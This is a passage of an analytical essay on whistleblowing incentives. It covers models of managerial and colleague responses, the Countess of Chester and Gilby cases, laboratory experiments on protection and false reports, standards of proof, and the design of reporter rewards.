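Holding managers liable works only if the truth is likely to come out. Suppose managers who uphold a report lose 10, but gain 10 if it is genuine. Managers also lose 1 for each year the harm continues. They plan to move on soon, so they give each year half the weight of the year before. If a wrongly rejected report comes to light, it does so after three years. The table shows how sure they must be that a report is genuine before they uphold it.

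| Chance that the truth comes out | Penalty of 40 | Penalty of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 40% |

Doubling the penalty makes little difference in the top row. Managers who expect to stay, and who give each year 90% of the weight of the year before, would uphold every report even there. This is partly because the model assumes they suffer the continuing harm and the penalty whether or not the reporter is genuine.

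### When attacking the reporter pays

A colleague can also file complaints about the reporter, write up incidents or give hostile testimony. Managers can then reject the report by questioning the reporter's credibility, without having asked anyone to attack. The first complaint matters most because, if managers act on it, other colleagues learn that an attack is likely to succeed, and more may join in.

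Attacking leaves documents with names on them, whereas silence leaves nothing. Let g be what a colleague gains by attacking instead of just staying out, if the report fails. Let h be the extra harm an attacker suffers if the truth comes out later, and e the chance of that, reduced to allow for the delay. Attacking never pays when

g ≤ eh.

With g = 3 and h = 20, a colleague gains nothing on average by attacking once e reaches 15%, even if they are certain that managers will reject the report. If managers uphold the report, the investigation exposes the false case and the attacker suffers harm d. When e is below 15%, attacking is therefore worthwhile only if the colleague puts the chance of rejection above d/(g − eh + d). At e = 10% and d = 4, that threshold is 4/(3 − 2 + 4), or 80%.

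Ercole argues that no penalty can rule out silence in the same way, which seems right. In the example, a colleague who is sure that a report of severity 1 will succeed anyway gets 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 by joining in and 0 by staying out. A penalty on bystanders who ignored a rejected report doesn't affect that comparison. However, a later proposition in the paper contradicts the argument, stating that a large enough penalty on bystanders would make support the best choice for everybody.

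### Organised groups

In the model so far, each attacker has to guess what everybody else will do. A group that plans the attack together doesn't have to guess, and Ercole assumes that a large enough group always succeeds. Its members worry instead that somebody will later reveal the plan.

Suppose each member has a chance ρ of talking. A group of m stays secret with probability (1 − ρ)^m. If a member gains 4 from success and loses 15 if the plan comes out, the expected payoff is

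4(1 − ρ)^m − 15[1 − (1 − ρ)^m].

At ρ = 5%, this is +0.5 for a group of four and −0.3 for a group of five. Extra members add risk without making success more certain, so the best conspiracy is the smallest one that can convince the managers. If leniency for members who confess raised ρ to 10%, even a group of three would expect to lose.

### How rejected reports damage later ones

NHS chief executives stay in post for three to four years on average, according to research that Ercole cites, so new managers often inherit files on reports they didn't handle. A file might list an earlier report as "unsubstantiated" without recording whether anyone investigated it.

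Suppose a new manager thinks the hospital is equally likely to have a good reporting culture, in which 90% of reports are genuine, or a bad one, in which 30% are. The manager also believes that predecessors investigated half of all reports. A report is labelled "unsubstantiated" unless somebody investigated it and found it genuine. The label therefore appears on 55% of reports in a good culture and 85% in a bad one, so each labelled report on file makes the manager think a bad culture is more likely.

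| "Unsubstantiated" reports on file | Chance that the culture is good | Chance that the next report is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 39% | 54% |
| 3 | 21% | 43% |
| 5 | 10% | 36% |

All five earlier reports might have been true. But if managers must be 85% sure that a report is genuine before they act, colleagues must be ten times as likely to support the next one if it is genuine as if it is malicious. With no earlier reports on file, 3.8 times would have been enough.

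The damage is greater where people trust the system. If the new manager believes that predecessors investigated 90% of reports, one entry lowers the chance that the next report is genuine from 60% to 42%. A manager who stays doesn't make this mistake, because they know that the entry means nothing if they rejected the report without looking into it. Fabricated complaints about the reporter also go into the file and make the inference worse. The model assumes that new managers don't learn how often their predecessors refused to investigate. If they did, the effect would weaken.

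### The Countess of Chester Hospital

Newborn deaths at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England rose in 2015 and 2016, and senior doctors came to suspect a nurse, Lucy Letby. Jersey Evening Post's *Doctor told to apologise after Lucy Letby ‘murderer’ claim, inquiry told* reports that Letby brought a grievance after the hospital moved her to other duties, and that seven consultants signed a joint letter of apology to her. A jury later convicted her of murdering seven babies. The public inquiry under Lady Justice Thirlwall reported in September 2026. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), it found that doctors had raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on, that managers repeatedly failed to go to the police, and that some babies would have lived if the hospital had acted sooner.

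The inquiry didn't examine whether the convictions were sound, which is disputed. Private Eye argues that deliberate harm is the least likely explanation for the deaths, and the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice in England has the case. The criticism of the managers doesn't depend on the answer, because they knew of a serious suspicion that only the police could have tested. Their lawyer accepted in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) that they should have involved the police from the end of June 2016, but said that no guidance existed on allegations based on a gut feeling.

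Ercole uses the hospital as an example of the problem, but the case fits only part of the model, because the doctors did support one another. If seven consultants weren't enough, the managers may have been unwilling to act whatever the level of support, and making it safer for colleagues to testify would not have changed that. The model allows for managers like these, but it then explains little about the role of colleagues.

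The case is better evidence that a dispute over credibility can follow a report. According to Switalskis, a law firm that represents some of the families, one consultant testified that the hospital had used an outside review to discredit the department.

Susan Gilby, who ran the hospital from 2018 to 2022, then became a whistleblower herself. The Employment Tribunal's *Gilby v Countess of Chester Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust and another* (2025) found that she raised concerns in 2022 about the behaviour of the trust's chair, Ian Haythornthwaite, and that he and other senior officers formed a group called Project Countess to force her out. They would agree a settlement only if she withdrew her allegations. The trust then suspended her over baseless misconduct allegations, and favourable appraisals, e-mails and phone messages disappeared. She resigned, and the tribunal treated this as unfair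 dismissal. According to Personnel Today, the group consisted of Haythornthwaite and three other senior figures, and he resigned after the ruling. The BMA, the doctors' union, puts Gilby's award at £1.4 million.

A group of four is about as small as the model predicts, and it removed its target. But the plotters ran the hospital, while the model's conspirators are colleagues trying to persuade managers. In the model, a member's confession exposes the plan, but here Gilby sued and the tribunal process forced out the evidence. This suggests that a reporter's ability to pay for a long legal case may deter conspiracies more than their members' consciences do.

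The group formed about two years after prosecutors charged Letby, when the hospital was already under intense scrutiny. Ercole's explanation would be that general scrutiny deters lone attackers but has much less effect on a group that believes it can keep its secret.

### Amnesty, publication and prompt investigation

Ercole mainly proposes an amnesty for colleagues who support a report, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. The amnesty removes φH from the threshold, so in the example θ* falls from 7 or 5 to 3. Colleagues could also agree openly to testify together, since they would have nothing to hide.

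The calculation assumes that s* stays fixed, which is doubtful. With an amnesty, a colleague who has harmed patients has a reason to support any report that might bring immunity, so managers should treat support as weaker evidence and ask for more of it. If s* rose from 50% to 75%, the threshold with an amnesty would be 7, as high as it was under full scrutiny without one. It also matters whom an amnesty would excuse. *Thirlwall Inquiry* (Lowden, 2026) reports that Thirlwall counted the NHS's "no blame" culture among its wider failings.

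A more modest version would have investigators first establish whether one person or a whole team was at fault, and keep a witness's evidence separate from questions about the witness's own conduct. This might lower φ from 1 to 0.5 without excusing anyone.

The second proposal would have each trust publish the outcome of every report under the trust's name, along with what later happened to patients. New managers could then see which "unsubstantiated" reports had turned out to be true, and colleagues who attacked a reporter would be more likely to be exposed. The national figures on speaking up are anonymised, so they can't be used for either purpose. But in a small department, publishing a report's outcome could identify the reporter, and a trust worried about its published record might discourage staff from reporting at all.

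Ercole also wants trusts to investigate suspected collusion at once, separately from the original report. If they wait, patients may continue to suffer harm, the file gets worse, and the group can do the same to somebody else. Confirmed collusion also makes the original report more credible, assuming people are likelier to conspire against a true report than a malicious one. That is plausible, but colleagues who honestly think a report is wrong will also talk to one another and complain. Hammond points out in *The Lessons of the Lucy Letby Case* that Letby's grievance against the consultants succeeded. A guilty nurse's grievance could look much the same on paper as an innocent nurse's.

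The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* would remove much of the managers' discretion. By 31 March 2027, NHS England would have to issue a one-page protocol obliging managers to act immediately on any good-faith suspicion that a member of staff has deliberately harmed a patient, even if they don't believe it. In the model this sets s* to zero, so the report succeeds without any colleagues' support. The protocol would have helped the Countess of Chester doctors more than an amnesty. However, it applies only to deliberate harm, and managers can still do nothing if they record that a concern is obviously irrational or malicious. A manager who wanted to suppress a report would probably use that exception.

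### Evidence for the assumptions

Nobody has measured the model's parameters. Ercole states that usable data don't exist and offers the model as a plausibility argument. In the model, short tenure, weak outside scrutiny and managers' control over careers are together enough to produce the failures that inquiries keep finding. The evidence doesn't show that short tenure is peculiar to the NHS. Hospital chief executives in the United States last about five years, and about a quarter of those in Germany leave each year.

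The evidence for the assumption about testimony is mostly indirect. Many staff at Mid Staffordshire came forward only after the inquiry that reported in 2013 had begun. This fits a model in which colleagues wait until speaking is safe, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as that nobody had asked them before. A review at University Hospitals Birmingham described both colleagues and managers labelling people who raised concerns as difficult or clinically weak, which is better evidence for attacks than for fear of incriminating oneself. All these cases come from scandals. Hospitals where colleagues backed a report and managers dealt with it don't become the subject of inquiries, so the cases can't show how often the model's bad outcomes happen.

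The model offers one explanation for why reforms fade. After an inquiry, staff at the hospital it examined learn that attackers and silent managers will be exposed, so behaviour there improves, while other hospitals carry on as before. In its evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the Department of Health and Social Care (2025) conceded that governments had often accepted an inquiry's recommendations without getting the change they expected. This is consistent with Ercole's account, but poor implementation of the recommendations could also explain it.

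Ercole also notes that the model treats management as a single person, although a board member and a ward manager may want different things, and gives all colleagues the same payoffs, although a junior doctor on a short contract has more to fear than a senior consultant. The model assumes that colleagues decide once and the case ends, but some disputes last for years. Christopher Day, a doctor, took a case to the Court of Appeal in 2017 to settle whether whistleblowing law covered him, and he and the trust were still in litigation in August 2025 (*Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust*, Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2025). Ercole suggests modelling such disputes as a war of attrition, in which continuing drains both sides and the one that runs out of money or allies first loses.

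## False reports and whether true ones are believed

In Ercole's game, managers must decide whether a reporter is genuine or vexatious, which only the reporter knows. Regulators and prosecutors have the same problem, and a law that makes reporting safer can make it worse by also encouraging false reports.

Suppose 30 of every 100 firms misbehave. Insiders report 30% of the guilty firms and falsely accuse 2% of the clean ones. An investigator receives 9 true reports and 1.4 false ones, so an accusation is true with probability 9/10.4, or 87%. Suppose a new law then bars firms from dismissing anyone who reports, and insiders now report 60% of the guilty firms and falsely accuse 30% of the clean ones. The investigator receives 18 true reports and 21 false ones, so an accusation is true with probability 18/39, or 46%. An investigator who acts only on accusations that are at least 50% likely to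 be true would act on every report before the law and on none after it, so the number of guilty firms caught falls from 9 to zero even though the number of true reports doubles.

Whether the investigator should act on a report depends on how much more likely a report is at a guilty firm than at a clean one. The law reduced that ratio from 15 to 2. Because clean firms outnumber guilty ones by 70 to 30, the investigator needs a ratio of at least 70/30, or about 2.3, to act. With 60% of insiders at guilty firms reporting, the investigator would still act if no more than about 26% of insiders at clean firms made false reports.

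An investigator without such a threshold may still not have time to pursue every report. With enough staff for ten investigations and no way to tell true reports from false ones, the investigator would catch about 8.7 guilty firms before the law and 4.6 after it.

Honest insiders who see that nobody acts on reports may stop reporting, while those who only want job protection continue, because reporting is enough to secure it. This can make reports even less informative. If the only remaining reports come from 30% of insiders at guilty and clean firms alike, an accused firm is no more likely to be guilty than any other.

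### An experiment with prosecutors

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in the laboratory with 648 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, participants played in new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a passive third party.

The employer first learned whether the employee's productivity was high or low, and then chose whether to misbehave, which earned the employer 50 points and cost the third party 70. The employee decided whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate, both for the case where the employer misbehaved and for the case where the employer did not. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had asked. An investigation always revealed the truth. If it found the employer guilty, the employer paid a fine of 60 and the third party got 20 back. Finally, the employer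 could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing instead of a wage of 40. A high-productivity employee was worth 80 to the employer, a low-productivity employee 30 and a replacement 70, so employers had a reason to dismiss low-productivity employees whether or not they had reported anything.

Compared with doing nothing, the prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one. A prosecutor who cared only about points would therefore investigate when the probability that a report was true exceeded 20/(20 + 10), or two-thirds.

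The economists' model assumes that workers dislike undetected misbehaviour and that some employers dislike keeping a worker who reported them. Without protection, low-productivity workers expect dismissal anyway, so they lose nothing by telling the truth. High-productivity workers weigh their dislike of the misbehaviour against the risk to their wage. If reporting protects a worker from dismissal, low-productivity workers always report, even when the employer is honest, while high-productivity workers report all misbehaviour and make no false reports. The model therefore predicts that protection leads to some false reports but also to more detection, and to less misbehaviour by employers of high-productivity workers.

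| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Low-productivity workers who reported misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
| High-productivity workers who reported misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| Low-productivity workers who accused an honest employer | 23% | 81% |
| High-productivity workers who accused an honest employer | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
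| Misbehaviour that went undetected | 29% | 38% |
| Employers of low-productivity workers who misbehaved | 38% | 39% |
| Employers of high-productivity workers who misbehaved | 42% | 56% |

Protection increased reporting, as the model predicted, but prosecutors responded to fewer of the reports, so detection didn't improve. Misbehaviour didn't fall either, and the apparent rise among employers of high-productivity workers wasn't statistically significant. Based on the rates in the table, only about 13% of misbehaviour would have gone undetected if prosecutors had kept investigating 93% of reports. But they would also have investigated about 65% of honest employers, compared with 33% without protection.

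The model predicts better detection because it assumes that acting on every report is worthwhile for prosecutors. With these payoffs, that assumption was doubtful. Even if every worker had reported exactly as the model predicts, only about 61% of reports would have been true at the rates of misbehaviour in the right-hand column, and prosecutors need two-thirds to be true for acting on them to be worthwhile.

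The false reports by high-productivity workers are harder to explain, because employers almost never dismissed such workers for staying silent. An earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), looked at the 44 participants who were in this position under the protective rule. Sixteen never made a false report and ten always did. Those ten were markedly more risk-averse, so they may have reported falsely as a precaution against dismissal that had no downside for them.

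### Why prosecutors doubted good reports

Two further versions restricted protection. In one, a report protected the worker only if the prosecutor investigated it. The other also required the investigation to find misbehaviour, so a liar gained nothing.

| When a report protects the worker | Low-productivity workers who accused an honest employer | Reports that were true | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
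|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 23% | 71% | 93% |
| Always | 81% | 58% | 65% |
| If the prosecutor investigates | 72% | 54% | 79% |
| If the investigation finds misbehaviour | 19% | 76% | 79% |

Prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both of the last two rows, although the share of true reports rose from 54% to 76%. If false reports alone made them hesitate, they should have investigated far more often under the strictest rule. Reports under that rule were more reliable than without any protection, yet prosecutors ignored a fifth of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors underestimate how reliable reports are whenever protection exists. The pattern was the same in early and late rounds, so experience didn't correct it.

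The economists interpreted these results differently in 2017 and 2020, although the investigation rates were the same. In the 2017 draft, they concluded that false reports had made prosecutors less responsive and weakened deterrence, and that stricter conditions worked better than the easy access to protection recommended by the G20 group of large economies. They compared the investigation rates under the strictest rule (79%) and the loosest (65%) and attributed the difference to the drop in false reports. But those two rules also differ in whether the employer always learns of the report. In the 2020 version, they compared the last two rows of the table, where only the treatment of false reports changes, and found no difference. They concluded that false reports explain only part of the prosecutors' reluctance, and added that they weren't recommending the strictest rule. The later interpretation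 is better supported on this point, although prosecutors made the fewest wrong decisions under the strictest rule, 23% against 41% under the loosest.

Prosecutors also investigated unreliable reports more often than their own points justified. The draft's explanation is that some cared about the third party. A prosecutor who gives the third party's losses 22% as much weight as their own would investigate a report with a 58% chance of being true. In a separate game at the end of the session, participants divided 100 points between themselves and another person. Under the loosest rule, those who split the points equally were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept everything.

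Finally, the economists made a replacement worker no better than a low-productivity one, so employers had no business reason to dismiss anyone. Protection then raised the reporting of real misbehaviour from about half of cases to more than 90%. False reports rose from about 5% to more than half. By the published rates, the share of reports that were true fell from about 89% to 47%, close to the invented example at the start of this section. Prosecutors investigated 94% of reports without protection and 65% with it, so they detected about 62% of misbehaviour in both versions. But misbehaviour by employers of low-productivity workers fell from 50% to 32% with protection.

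### When every report leads to an investigation

In Wallmeier and Promann's experiment, combining immunity with anonymity led to many more false complaints, but it almost eliminated embezzlement, probably because every complaint triggered an investigation.

That experiment also shows why the share of true reports is a poor measure of a reporting system. About 79% of complaints were true without protection, but only about 13% were true with both protections, partly because the system had nearly eliminated embezzlement. A regulator who looked only at the complaints would wrongly conclude that the system had failed.

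Investigating every report is practical only if investigations are cheap and do little harm to innocent people. In Wallmeier and Promann's game, each investigation cost the manager 10 points, a fifth of the profit from embezzling. Where an investigation can end a career, somebody has to screen the reports first and decide which to believe, so credibility becomes a problem again.

### How much proof to ask for

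The law can discourage false reports by making protection harder to get. Under US and British law and the G20's recommendations, whistleblowers generally need only a reasonable belief that wrongdoing occurred, and they often keep their protection if that belief turns out to be wrong. Lawmakers chose this standard because a stricter one might silence honest insiders who can't be sure of proving their case.

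The break-even formula supports the objection. With a benefit of 100 from an upheld report, a cost of 10 and a punishment of 90, the break-even probability is 53% if the law protects only insiders whose accusation is proved, and 10% if it protects everyone who reports. The stricter rule therefore deters honest insiders whose chance of proving their case is between 10% and 53%, which probably includes many who have seen something but have no documents.

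The 2017 draft has the only direct test of this objection. In one version with the strictest rule, investigations missed 30% of real misbehaviour, so an honest worker could report, fail to get protection and be exposed to the employer. Honest reporting fell from 92% to 86% among low-productivity workers and from 80% to 76% among high-productivity workers, but neither fall was significant.

That is weak reassurance, because the workers were risking little. Low-productivity workers expected dismissal even if they kept quiet. A high-productivity worker who reported lost the job only if the prosecutor investigated (73% of the time), the investigation failed (30%) and the employer then retaliated. If employers retaliated 30% of the time, as they did without protection, the expected loss was about 2.6 points of a 40-point wage. Someone whose career is at stake may behave differently.

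Real investigations also take time, whereas in the experiment the truth came out before the employer could dismiss anyone. In *Heinisch v. Germany*, several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal of a geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer, and she won protection only at the European Court of Human Rights.

A standard between these extremes can work if honest insiders meet it much more often than liars do. Suppose an honest insider has the same benefit, cost and punishment as before, and a 40% chance that the investigator upholds the report. If the report fails, the employer punishes the insider unless they meet the standard for protection. Suppose also that a false reporter is about to lose a job worth 30 to them, and keeps it only by meeting the standard. The percentages in this table are invented.

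| Standard for protection | Honest insiders who meet it when the report fails | False reporters who meet it | Value of reporting to the honest insider | Value of reporting to the false reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report | 100% | 100% | +30 | +20 |
| Reasonable belief, on the reporter's word | 90% | 60% | +25 | +8 |
| Reasonable belief, with some documents | 70% | 20% | +14 | −4 |
| Proof of wrongdoing | 0% | 0% | −24 | −10 |

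Only the third standard separates honest insiders from false reporters. Any standard would do so if honest insiders met it more than 44% of the time and false reporters met it less than a third of the time. We can't tell from the Hamburg experiments whether such a standard exists, because every report in them looked the same to the prosecutor. There may be no such standard where liars can copy documents or choose ambiguous facts.

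Fining people for proven lies would be another way to separate false reporters from honest ones. Under the second standard in the table, a fine of 50 with a 20% chance of being caught lowers the false reporter's expected payoff by 10, which is enough to keep them quiet. If courts mistake one honest report in 20 for a lie, the same fine lowers the honest insider's expected payoff by 2.5, and they still report. The fine works only if courts rarely make that mistake. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model such fines together with judicial errors, standards of proof and rewards, and note that false reports made for money haven't been a major problem in several US programmes. The US Department of Labor, which handles many retaliation claims, can't penalise failed ones.

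Nobody knows how many false reports real protection laws attract. The US Labor Department's safety agency dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but a dismissed claim may be true and poorly documented, or may concern conduct the law doesn't cover. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces than in their experiment, because a real accuser may lose friends and future jobs.

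### Responding to the motive

The right response to a tip also depends on why people send tips, so Heyes and Kapur reject both routinely pursuing complaints and imposing maximum penalties as general rules.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how both results can arise. It uses the same 100 firms, 30 of them guilty. Investigating a guilty firm benefits society by 10 and investigating an innocent one harms it by 10, while the regulator pays nothing in either case. Insiders who want a clear conscience send 9 true reports and 1.4 false ones whatever the regulator does, so investigating all of these reports is worth 90 − 14 = 76 to society.

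Vengeful insiders report only because they want the employer to suffer, so they send more complaints when the regulator is more likely to act. If the regulator pursued everything, they would complain about 16 firms, guilty or not, of which 4.8 would be guilty and 11.2 innocent. Pursuing all of these complaints is worth 48 − 112 = −64. If the regulator can't tell the two kinds of insider apart and pursues a share ρ of complaints, the vengeful send 16ρ complaints and the regulator pursues 16ρ² of them. The total value is

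76ρ − 64ρ²,

which is largest when ρ is about 0.6. Pursuing 60% of complaints is worth 23, and pursuing all of them is worth 12. If every insider cared only about conscience, the regulator should pursue everything, and if every insider wanted revenge, it should pursue nothing.

A smaller fine can also help. If halving the fine halves the number of vengeful complaints, pursuing every complaint becomes worth 76 − 32 = 44. A regulator would have to weigh this gain against the smaller fine's effect on how many firms misbehave, which the example leaves out.

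How much this matters depends on how many reporters want revenge. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey of more than 42,000 US government employees, in which concern for others was the strongest predictor of reporting. People who valued loyalty to their own group more were less likely to report, and employees' opinions of their employer made little difference. These findings count against the idea that whistleblowers act on grudges. But the survey relies on what employees say about themselves, and someone who had made a malicious complaint would be unlikely to describe it that way.

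In the Hamburg experiment, 23% of low-productivity workers would have accused an honest employer even without protection, when an accusation could not save their jobs. The model predicted that none would. Some of them may have wanted revenge on an employer who was about to dismiss them.

### True reports about small things

Reports can become less effective even if they are all true. In the court game by Beim and colleagues, the higher court learns the facts when it reviews a case, so a whistleblower never gains by reporting a ruling that the higher court would uphold. But reports of minor defiance still make the higher court less responsive to all reports.

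The paper's formulas show how large the effect can be. In the example Beim and colleagues use for their graphs, the two courts disagree about cases whose facts lie between 0 and 0.8 on a scale. Defiance is most serious at 0, where the lower court gains least from it. In this table, the facts of cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the whistleblower reports all defiance at least as serious as a given level.

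| Defiance that the whistleblower reports | Disputed cases in which the lower court defies the higher one | Chance that the higher court reviews a reported case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | – |
| Only the most serious 55% of disputed cases | 45% | 36% |
| The most serious 75% | 54% | 32% |
| All | 65% | 26% |

In the second row, the lower court obeys in every case where the whistleblower would report defiance, so the whistleblower never has to report anything. In the third and fourth rows, the whistleblower also complains about milder defiance, which the lower court would risk even if the higher court knew all the facts. These complaints don't stop the milder defiance, and the lower court starts to defy the higher court in more serious cases too.

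Judges seem to understand that complaining too often makes each complaint less credible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, warned dissenting judges of the "danger of crying wolf too often". Beim and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the US Supreme Court gives particular attention to the solicitor general, the government's lawyer before the court. The solicitor general petitions the court much less often than appeal judges write dissents. They also predict that a conservative higher court should take a complaint about a liberal ruling more seriously from a fairly liberal judge than from a very conservative one, since the liberal judge would complain only about something serious. They suggest how to test this prediction with existing data on judges' votes but don't run the test.

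In a company, an accusation from a loyal employee with a good job should persuade an investigator more than one from somebody who complains every month. This difference also gives the institution a reason to describe the reporter as a habitual complainer, whether or not the report is true.

False reports and trivial ones need different remedies. A fine for lying does not deter true complaints about small matters, and requiring documents may not either. A filing cost would discourage both kinds of report, but it would also keep out honest insiders with serious complaints and little money. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett consider how good information gets lost among poor tips, and compare government agencies that sift the tips themselves with "qui tam" suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf. A lawyer paid only if the case succeeds has a reason to turn away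 weak accusations before they reach a court, but also true ones too small to be worth suing over.

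## Rewards for reporting

Screening out false reports doesn't help an honest insider who expects to be worse off for making a true one. Protection alone isn't enough to get insiders to report if they have no motive of their own, so some programmes pay for reports. Most research on these payments is about how large they need to be and what other effects they have.

### The smallest reward that works

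Let π be the chance that the recipient upholds the report, and R a reward that the insider receives only if that happens. In Ercole's condition, the reward simply adds to the benefit B, so the insider speaks if

π(B + R) − (1 − π)P − c ≥ 0.

Solving for R gives the smallest reward that works:

R ≥ [c + (1 − π)P]/π − B.

The table uses B = 0, c = 10 and P = 100. Its last column assumes that the institution punishes every reporter, including those who turn out to be right.

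| Chance of success π | Smallest reward | Average payment per report | Smallest reward if punishment is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37.5 | 30 | 137.5 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 450 | 90 | 550 |

The reward rises steeply as π falls because it has to cover a larger expected loss and the insider collects it less often. Raising the chance of success can therefore be cheaper than raising the reward. Suppose 20 insiders each know of a different wrongdoer. At π = 0.5, the programme pays 120 to ten of them, 1,200 in all, and catches ten wrongdoers. If more investigators raise π to 0.8, it pays 37.5 to 16 of them, 600 in all, and catches 16. Hiring the investigators saves money if they cost less than 600, and it also catches six more wrongdoers. More investigators raise π only if reports fail for lack of attention, since they can't help an insider who has no evidence.

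A large reward with a small chance of success is also a poor offer to anyone who dislikes risk. At π = 0.2, the insider has an 80% chance of losing 110 and a 20% chance of gaining 440.

Many programmes pay a share of the fine, which ties the reward to the size of the case. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10–30% of the penalty. At 30%, a reward of 450 requires a fine of 1,500, and a reward of 37.5 requires only 125. If insiders think their reports will probably fail, they will report only the biggest cases under such a programme.

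### Rewards and liars

In the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, an employee who files a case receives R if the court convicts the firm and pays a fine f for lying if the court acquits it. The firm retaliates with P either way. Courts make mistakes, so they convict a guilty firm with probability a and an innocent one with probability b. A reward works if it attracts true accusations but not false ones, which means

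[P + (1 − a)f]/a < R ≤ [P + (1 − b)f]/b.

With P = 100 and f = 50, the range depends heavily on the courts:

| Guilty firms convicted | Innocent firms convicted | Rewards that work |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 108 to 2,950 |
| 80% | 20% | 137.5 to 700 |
| 60% | 40% | 200 to 325 |

Buccirossi and colleagues show that R = f + 2P, or 250 here, always works if courts are wrong less than half the time in both kinds of case. But a real programme offers the same terms to insiders who face different punishments. Suppose P varies from 50 to 150. With the courts in the middle row, any reward from just over 200 up to 450 works for everybody. With those in the last row, an insider facing P = 150 needs more than 283 to report, but any reward above 200 tempts an insider facing P = 50 to lie, so no single reward works. Buccirossi and colleagues likewise advise against rewards in countries with weak courts.

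A reward outside the range also weakens a firm's incentive to obey the law. Suppose a convicted firm pays 100 and the courts are those in the middle row. If employees report only guilty firms, breaking the law is profitable only when the gain exceeds 80. If they report every firm, an honest firm expects to lose 20 anyway, so breaking the law is more profitable than obeying it when the gain exceeds 60. If the reward is too small for anyone to report, breaking the law is always profitable.

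Heavier fines for lying allow larger rewards. Tripling f to 150 moves the range in the middle row to 162.5–1,100. Few employees could pay a fine proportionate to a reward of millions, so Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards need criminal penalties for lying. They suggest that Europe's milder penalties may explain why reward programmes face more opposition there.

A legislature that strengthens protection may need to lower the reward. Cutting P from 100 to 20, for example, moves the range in the middle row to 37.5–300, so a reward of 400, which only honest insiders would have claimed before, now attracts liars too. The paper's formula implies this effect, although its summary of policy effects has the sign for protection reversed. A stricter standard of proof raises both ends of the range, and only more accurate courts widen it in both directions.

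A guilty firm can also bribe an employee not to report, and if it expects to lose 80 from a report, it will pay up to 80. If nobody retaliates and the fine for lying equals the reward, the employee expects 0.8R − 0.2R from reporting, so the reward has to exceed 133 to be worth more than the largest bribe. That is more than the firm's whole fine, while US programmes pay at most 30% of it. The reward can be smaller if a bribe is difficult or dangerous to arrange. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore oppose making employees report internally before they can claim a reward, since that would give guilty managers a chance to offer a bribe.

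### Reporting inside the firm

Companies worry that rewards will tempt employees to bypass the compliance office. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) models an employee who learns of a crime the firm is about to commit. The employee can report it to the compliance office, and doing so makes the crime less profitable. The firm then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, the employee can report the crime outside the firm and claim the reward, R.

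In Iwasaki's numerical example, the crime does 120 of harm, and the employee feels a tenth of that as a personal loss. An outside report reduces the firm's payoff by 50. The firm's gain from the crime is somewhere between 0 and 100, or between 0 and 50 after an internal report. Reporting costs the employee up to 15 inside the firm and up to 13 outside it. The model's formulas give:

| Reward | Would report a crime outside | Report the plan inside | Firms that commit the crime |
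|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 38% | 14% | 78% |
| 10 | 77% | 21% | 53% |
| 13 | 100% | 18% | 41% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 46% |
| 19 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Without a reward, nobody reports outside, so the firm commits the crime whatever the compliance office does, and telling the office is pointless. A moderate reward makes the threat of an outside report credible, so an internal report can persuade the firm to stop. A large reward leaves the employee better off if the crime happens, so they keep quiet until they can report it for the reward. Internal reporting peaks at a reward of √(2 × 13 × 12/3), or about 10, where 13 is the most an employee can lose by reporting outside and 12 is the employee's personal loss from the crime. A reward of 13 is best for society because every crime is then reported outside, although there are slightly fewer internal reports.

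An employee who felt half as much of the harm would be most likely to report internally at a reward of about 7. This fits Iwasaki's later finding, in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (2025), that outside rewards discourage internal reporting less among people who care about others.

Iwasaki disagrees with Buccirossi and colleagues about internal channels because they assume different wrongdoers. Iwasaki assumes an honest compliance office that can't be bribed, whereas Buccirossi and colleagues assume that the top managers are the criminals. Iwasaki's example of an internal report is closer to the model by Buccirossi and colleagues. An employee of Beech-Nut, a US baby food company, warned the company that its supplier was probably selling it sugar syrup as apple concentrate. Beech-Nut kept selling the juice as pure, and the employee reported it outside the company.

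### Whom the employer hires

A reward may also keep some people from being hired in the first place. In *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, De Mot and Mungan (2024) model an employer who can commit a crime with or without hiring a worker. If the employer hires no one, the crime goes undetected, but a worker who sees it may report it, and a larger reward makes a report more likely.

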